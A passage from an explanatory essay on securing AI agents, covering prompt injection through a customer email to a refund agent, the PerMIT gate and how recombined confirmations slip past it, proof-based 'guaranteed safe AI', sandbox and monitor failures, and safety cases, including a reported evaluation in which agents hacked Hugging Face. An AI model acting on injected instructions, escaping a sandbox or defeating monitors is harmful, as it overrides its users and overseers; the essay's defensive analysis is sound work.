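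The engine also counts only within a session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count, so a caller who can open sessions freely can get around a limit of 50 per session. Cedar's automated analysis doesn't cover rules about history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. For refunds, keeping the total in the shop's database seems better, since that total covers every session and the policies can still be analyzed. Dogwood is more useful for a rule like "sell these shares only if someone approved the sale within the past hour", if the shop or bank has no record of its own to check.

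### An instruction in a customer's email

All the policies so far give the wrong result in the manager's case. The manager may refund 60 and the agent acts under the manager's identity, so the engine returns Allow. The request has the same four parts whether the manager typed the instruction or a customer hid it in an email that the agent was summarising. Security researchers call the second case prompt injection.

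Cedar itself has a version of this problem. If a program builds a policy by pasting in a user's text, an attacker can supply text that ends the policy early and permits everything. Cedar's documentation recommends templates, which treat the user's text as a value rather than as policy code. Language models have no equally reliable equivalent. The manager's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one stream of text, and the model may act on either.

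*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tries to restore the separation from outside the model. It addresses agents with memory that lasts across sessions, where a planted instruction can lie dormant until a later session. PerMIT treats as trusted only what the user typed and what somebody has confirmed at a gate. It stores everything else, including emails and tool output, as untrusted. The agent that plans and acts can't read untrusted text. It receives a handle, a label that stands for the text, while a separate model with no tools searches the stored material. To use the text behind a handle in a sensitive tool, such as a refund, the agent must go through the gate, which displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction.

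The team proved two theorems about this arrangement and checked them in Lean. The first, in simplified form, is about actions:

> Every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what the user confirmed for that tool.

If the email contains a request for a refund of 60 and the manager didn't type that amount, the gate must display it and receive approval before the refund can go ahead.

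The second theorem is about the agent's choices. Take two runs in which the user types the same things and the agent starts from the same state with the same random numbers, but the untrusted material differs. In one run the email contains a hidden instruction, and in the other it doesn't. Let DT be everything the gate displays together with the decisions made there, and Beh everything the agent does. Then

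> DT(run 1) = DT(run 2) ⟹ Beh(run 1) = Beh(run 2)

The hidden instruction can therefore influence the agent only by changing something the gate displays. This holds for any model, however readily it follows such instructions, and for runs of any length.

What a confirmation permits is broader than most users would expect. It covers one exact value for one tool, and Jiang and colleagues state that it doesn't bind the task, the purpose, the time, the value's position in the request or the other values beside it. Suppose the manager does this:

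- On Monday, she confirms order 17 and an amount of 60 for the refund tool.
- On Tuesday, she confirms order 18 and an amount of 5.

On Wednesday the agent refunds 60 on order 18. She has confirmed both the amount and the order number for this tool, so the first theorem holds, but she never approved that refund. The agent could also repeat Monday's refund. Cedar's policy 3 would stop the repeat, because the two refunds would total 120, which is more than the order's price. The policy would stop Wednesday's refund only if order 18 cost less than 65, since 5 was already refunded on Tuesday.

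The theorems also assume that the system labels every text by its true source, that nobody alters stored text, and that the gate displays what the agent will use. They cover runs that keep to PerMIT's interface, so the software that enforces the interface must also be correct. The Lean proofs cover only the single-user core, and for now the team supplies them on request, so outsiders can't rerun them as freely as the Signal proof.

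Everything then depends on the decisions at the gate. On Trojan Hippo, a set of attacks that plant an instruction in one session and trigger it in a later one, the team observed no successful attack when the agent's own model or a lightweight verifier made those decisions. That is encouraging for safety, but "confirmed" in the theorem then means that a model agreed, not that the manager did. PerMIT can also share memory between users. Once enough of them have endorsed an item for a tool, others can use it without confirming it. This works well for knowledge, such as how to fix a phone connection, but it is a poor basis for a refund, because strangers have no authority to spend the shop's money, however many of them endorse a value.

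### Valid documents about different refunds

The manager's confirmations of order 18 and of 60 were both genuine, and the error came only from combining them. Two documents from 2026 address this problem for the records that systems exchange, such as signed approvals and permits. Both are Internet-Drafts, working papers published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. They are individual submissions that no standards group has adopted, and they lapse after six months unless renewed. Schrock is affiliated with EMILIA Protocol, a company with a product in this area, and *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) has built-in support for the company's approval receipts.

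Its central point doesn't depend on the product. An agent might present a manager's signed approval to refund 60 on order 17 and a permit from the policy engine to refund 60 on order 18. Both signatures are valid, but neither refund has both documents. Schrock therefore has the shop compute a hash of the action it is about to perform and accept a document only if its protected contents identify that action. A shared session or a similar amount is not enough.

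A document can also cover the right action but be too old. In the draft's example, an approval by two people expires after 300 seconds and a permit after 600. The shop must set these requirements itself, because an agent that could set them could choose ones that its documents already meet.

A requirement such as "manager OR owner AND permit" can be read in two ways. Under the draft's strict left-to-right rule, a permit is always necessary. In Cedar, as in most programming languages, AND takes precedence over OR, so the manager's approval alone would be enough. AWS warns about the same ambiguity in English.

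When all the documents pass, the result is "SATISFIED", which Schrock distinguishes from "AUTHORIZED". The shop still has to apply its own rules, such as the clerk's limit, and check that nobody has already used the approval. Otherwise, two agents could each present the same valid documents and each pay 60. Preventing this requires a shared record that only one of them can mark as used, much as a single database operation prevents a double refund. A valid signature shows that the approval was signed with someone's key, but not that the manager read it or had the authority to give it.

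_The evidence.* Family_ (Msebenzi, 2026), a draft, defines signed records of what an agent has done, linked by hashes so that a reader can detect if any have been removed or reordered. Checking a record gives one of three verdicts, VALID, INVALID or UNVERIFIABLE, none of which authorizes an action. The company that runs the agent signs the records itself, so a valid record is that company's account of events. If the manager's agent had refunded 60 because of instructions in an email, an accurate record of the refund would be VALID.

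## The proposal that AI systems act only with a proof of safety

With Necula's proof-carrying code, a computer's owner can run a stranger's program without trusting the stranger. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to apply the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI could act only if it supplied a proof that the action was safe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) developed the idea into a family of methods they call guaranteed safe AI. They would also accept a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm.

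### World model, safety specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides an auditable proof or bound showing that the system satisfies the specification within the world model.

At the shop, the world model could include the rules that a refund of r raises the total refunded by r and that other agents may pay refunds at any moment. The specification would be that the total never exceeds the price. The verifier would pass a refund function that checks and updates the total in one database operation, and reject one that relies on a total it read two minutes earlier.

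A safety proof needs a world model because most harm happens after the system produces its output. Someone can prove that a drug-design program always produces a well-formed molecule without knowing anything about the human body, but they would need a model of the body to prove that the molecule is safe to swallow.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level requires no world model because the specification holds in every possible world.

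### The case for demanding a proof

Developers mostly test AI models by searching for dangerous behaviour, but the search can miss some of it. OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

Large amounts of testing support numerical claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. It would take about three million miles without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million. The estimate also assumes that driving conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive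 once they are used to such cars.

The proposal's supporters cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for using models but a weaker one for requiring proofs, because engineers use their models to estimate what a bridge can bear and then add a safety margin.

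The strongest argument for the proposal is that the author of a proof needn't be trustworthy. Finding a proof may take great intelligence, but checking one is mechanical and takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that however intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a falsehood, so people could safely use the work of an AI system they suspect of wanting to harm them. Philipp's agents already work this way on a small scale, since nobody reads their code or trusts their reports. A hostile author could still look for a bug in the checker, as the Collatz case showed, or for a harmful action that the specification permits.

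Tegmark and Omohundro would enforce the proof requirement in hardware. Processors would not run code without a proof, and machines that make DNA would not make a sequence without one. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, these checks would stop them at several stages, from the design software to the drones meant to spread it. They expect that most powerful systems running under these rules will not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. AI would instead discover a method and write it as an ordinary program with a proof. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a simple example in which a tool extracted an addition algorithm from a trained network as Python code, and Dafny proved that it adds any numbers correctly. He would outlaw AGI without quantitative safety bounds, as many countries outlaw untested drugs.

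### What became of the British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this work with £59 million. Its plan, published in early 2024, aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper". By April 2025, nine teams were working on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

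ARIA has since changed course twice. One change was to stop recruiting a team to train specialised AI models. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for the training to verification tools.

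ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but events had since ruled out that possibility. Existing projects will run to completion. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In her thesis, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will concentrate first on cybersecurity and end in late 2027.

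By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. They are meant to produce proofs for production software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices and systems that contain AI agents. ARIA has not shown that a gatekeeper can work, though nothing in this history rules it out. Most of the new projects protect things an AI system might attack rather than control the system itself.

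Researchers elsewhere still pursue the original idea. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes it but acknowledges that suitable world models "remain challenging to construct". *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn both a predictive model and a simpler symbolic model that tools can verify, and cites methods for measuring how far the two differ.

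*Containment Verification* (2026) presents a more limited system in which every external effect of an agent has to pass through a verified boundary. The guarantee holds regardless of the agent's goals, but it applies to a model of the boundary, not the Python code that runs. It also does not cover deception or manipulation, because the boundary checks actions without interpreting the agent's words. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring, a similarly limited check, is the only approach to verifying agents' plans that has demonstrably been deployed in production.

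### People and viruses are hard to model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that in the near term nobody will have an adequate world model for the most serious threats. To predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person, one would have to simulate the virus and the body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need to start from detailed measurements of that body. Google scientists' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

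Dickson also cites the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that the software would not fail because of bugs in its code, but this did not guarantee a successful landing. By one analysis, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of that risk.

A commenter on the essay replies that Dickson has made the task harder than the proposal requires. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine can compare a requested sequence with a list of known pathogens without simulating a body. The reply is fair, but a guarantee based on a list does not cover unlisted viruses, and new viruses are a large part of what people fear from AI.

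Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies of their own. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the verifier proves that an agent is safe for n steps within the model, and that at each step the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε. The agent is then safe in the real world with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 99.9% for ten steps but 37% for 10,000 steps. An agent that works for months would need an extremely accurate model. Somebody would also have to justify the value of ε, because it is an empirical estimate.

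They also suggest that the model can allow a range of human behaviour instead of predicting what people do. The verifier must then show that the system is safe for all of that behaviour. The refund proof, for example, allows customers to request any amount at any time. The method works when the system can prevent the harm whatever people do, but it fails for a chatbot. Some possible reader could misuse almost any sentence, so a gate that accounted for every reader would have to block nearly everything.

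They also reply that an AI system can seriously endanger humanity only if it can make complicated plans that work, and that it can do that only if sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the gate's model must cover every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker's model only has to be good enough for one. The attacker's model might also be inside a neural network that nobody can audit.

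Finally, they say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true and a real advantage, but it doesn't make the assumptions more accurate. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of 163 works, warns that even accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through observation, memory, planning or carrying out an action.

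### Harm without a formal definition

Even with a perfect world model, someone would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that the word is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They expect narrow definitions to work in narrow settings, such as a rule that a robot never collides with anyone. For a general assistant, they consider using a trained neural network to recognise harm within an otherwise formal specification. The proof would then establish only that the network never classifies an outcome as harmful, and an AI system searching for outputs that pass might find harmful ones that the network misses.

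Ammann's thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. By that measure, if a hospital's AI system fails to warn a doctor about a dangerous dose, the failure might not count as harm, because the patient is no worse off than if the system had done nothing. Ammann treats which risks are acceptable as a social question and has funded research on how the people affected could help decide it.

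Specifying that a program resists attack is usually easier than specifying that it harms nothing else. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly say that it is easy to write the requirement that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. But suppose an agent sends ordinary requests to other companies' servers, and one of those servers has an unknown bug that a certain series of requests would trigger. A proof that the agent never causes a crash would require a world model that includes that server's actual code.

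### Abstract programs, physical machines and proofs nobody reads

Philosophers and computer scientists argued about the value of program proofs long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer distinguished a program as an abstract object, about which people can prove theorems, from the same program as a cause of events in a physical machine. People can prove that 2 + 2 = 4, but no proof can settle whether a particular circuit produces 4, because that depends on its wiring and temperature.

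Fetzer was right, and seL4's developers acknowledge the point when they list working hardware among their assumptions. A proof therefore needs support from experience, and there is some. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified components such as seL4 withstood prolonged attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such experience also carries over from one program to the next, because many programs run on the same type of processor.

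Dickson raises a practical version of the objection by asking how anyone would know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Users of an online chatbot can't even compare hashes because they don't have the program, so they must take the company's word. Ammann lists this as an unsolved problem and notes that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it.

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a similar argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). In their view, mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, looked for mistakes and used the result in their own work, not because someone has derived it formally. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, and so could never earn the same trust.

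The response to Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis suggests that machine checking had been underestimated. Nobody read the proof's 17 million lines, but it still went through a social process, in which people examined the statement and the checkers instead of the steps.

It worked well there because the statement fits on one line and many people cared about it. Far fewer will read the 26,000 lines that the Signal proof depends on, and a company's private safety specification might have only a few readers. The 1979 argument therefore still applies to specifications. Ammann similarly concludes that, as proofs become easier to produce, trust will concentrate in specifications and assumptions, and ARIA is spending part of its money on tools to help people review them.

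### Rice's theorem and the cost of refusing

A mathematical objection seems to rule out the gate altogether. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. A simple case shows why this holds for overpaying. Take any program Q that can't pay anyone, and build this one:

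```
run Q
pay 120      // on an order of 100
```

A payment program could be written to run another program, Q, and then overpay. It would overpay if Q finishes, but not if Q runs forever. A perfect test for overpaying would therefore also show whether any given program Q finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

But a gate can accept only programs that come with a valid proof and refuse everything else, including safe programs that have no proof. It then only has to check the proofs it is given, not decide whether every program is safe. Checking a given proof always finishes, so neither theorem rules out such a gate.

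No improvement to the rules would eliminate these unnecessary refusals. Suppose every safe program had a proof that a sound gate accepts. To find out whether Q finishes, one computer could run Q while another tried every possible proof that the program above never overpays. Eventually either Q would finish or the second computer would find a proof, which would settle the question. But Turing showed that no method can settle it for every program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem specifically about gates for AI agents.

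A developer can usually rewrite a contrived program like this one so that it is easy to verify. If every payment goes through the repaired refund function, for example, the proof doesn't depend on what Q does. The more practical problem is that an AI system may fail to find a proof that exists. In Amrollahi and colleagues' study, requiring a proof would have blocked 316 functions that had passed their tests, most of them probably correct. Such failures are likely to become less common as models get better at writing proofs, at least for small programs with clear specifications.

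Refusing to act isn't always safe either. The shop can delay a refund, but a power grid needs some instruction every second. One arrangement in Ammann's thesis pairs the main controller with a monitor and a simpler backup, and certifies the behaviour of the combination. If the monitor rejects the main controller's instruction, the backup takes over. This requires proving that the backup is safe in every situation the main controller might leave behind.

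A company whose AI system refuses many useful actions may also lose customers to a competitor whose system doesn't. Tegmark's proposed law would prevent this by applying to every company, but it depends on the kind of agreement that ARIA now thinks is unlikely to come in time.

### The smaller promise of verified software

Kleppmann and de Moura's claim is much easier to defend because they want proofs about code, which require a model of a programming language or a processor but not of people, viruses or economies. Kleppmann expects AI to make such proofs cheap enough for ordinary software, and de Moura offered the verified compression library as an early example.

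Critics of the proposal mostly still support verifying software. Dickson expects code verification to remain worthwhile for systems such as power plants. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly supports verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. For example, verified software could stop a hostile AI system from breaking into a company's server, but not from persuading an employee to hand over the password.

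Many of those who promote verified software also earn money from it. AdaCore, Runtime Verification and Amazon sell products or services in this field, and de Moura has a stake in Lean's success. Kleppmann, an academic, has less to gain from any one product. Commercial interest can affect what a company chooses to prove and how broadly it uses the word "verified", as the dispute over Cryspen's libraries showed. It doesn't make the proofs less valid, since anyone can rerun those that are public.

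The price of verification is also uncertain. Verifying a 10,000-line component would cost tens of thousands of dollars at the Aeneas project's rate of a few dollars per line. ARIA offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for production-grade security software, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Those teams must also build the software, so the two amounts aren't directly comparable, but the Aeneas figure probably leaves out much of what a customer would have to pay for.

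### An argument made of many kinds of evidence

Aviation and nuclear power rely on a different method, the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It can include proofs, but it doesn't require everything to have one. A small safety case for the shop's refund agent might look like this:

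| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the price | Proof about the refund function | A payment that bypasses the function |
| The payment company does what the code expects | Tests on the company's real test service | A change to that service |
| Only permitted refunds go through | Policy engine and the owner's review of its rules | An instruction hidden in an email |
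| The shop notices if something goes wrong | Monitor that stops the agent at a daily limit | Small losses that stay under the limit |

The owner then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Here a test or a monitor can cover what the proof leaves out, whereas a single gate would need a world model that includes the payment company and the customers' emails.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that the companies developing the most advanced AI should be able to explain, in a safety case, why their systems are safe enough. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a safety case, but the two proposals differ on how much of the argument must be quantitative and based on an explicit model.

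OpenAI has begun to adopt the method for training. In July 2026, its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because AI models behave in new and complex ways at each new level of capability.

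The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups OpenAI's guidelines under alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find weaknesses, and keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. People make the final decisions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review the safety case and that each should be able to veto the training run. If nobody responds to a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

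The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and uses several layers of protection at every stage. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone can't reliably contain highly capable models.

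Several layers are safer than one only if they don't fail together. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each miss one attack in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss the same attack once in 10,000. But an AI system that has learned how both work might defeat them with one plan, which could bring the rate back to nearly one in 100. A safety case that multiplies the two figures would then be badly wrong, and no proof checker would catch the mistake, because the assumption of independence is usually a matter of judgement.

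The people who write a safety case also tend to want it to succeed. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined their work. To counter this, OpenAI's guidelines hold the senior managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. But those managers work for the company that wants the model, so an outside reviewer with the power to stop a run would be a stronger safeguard.
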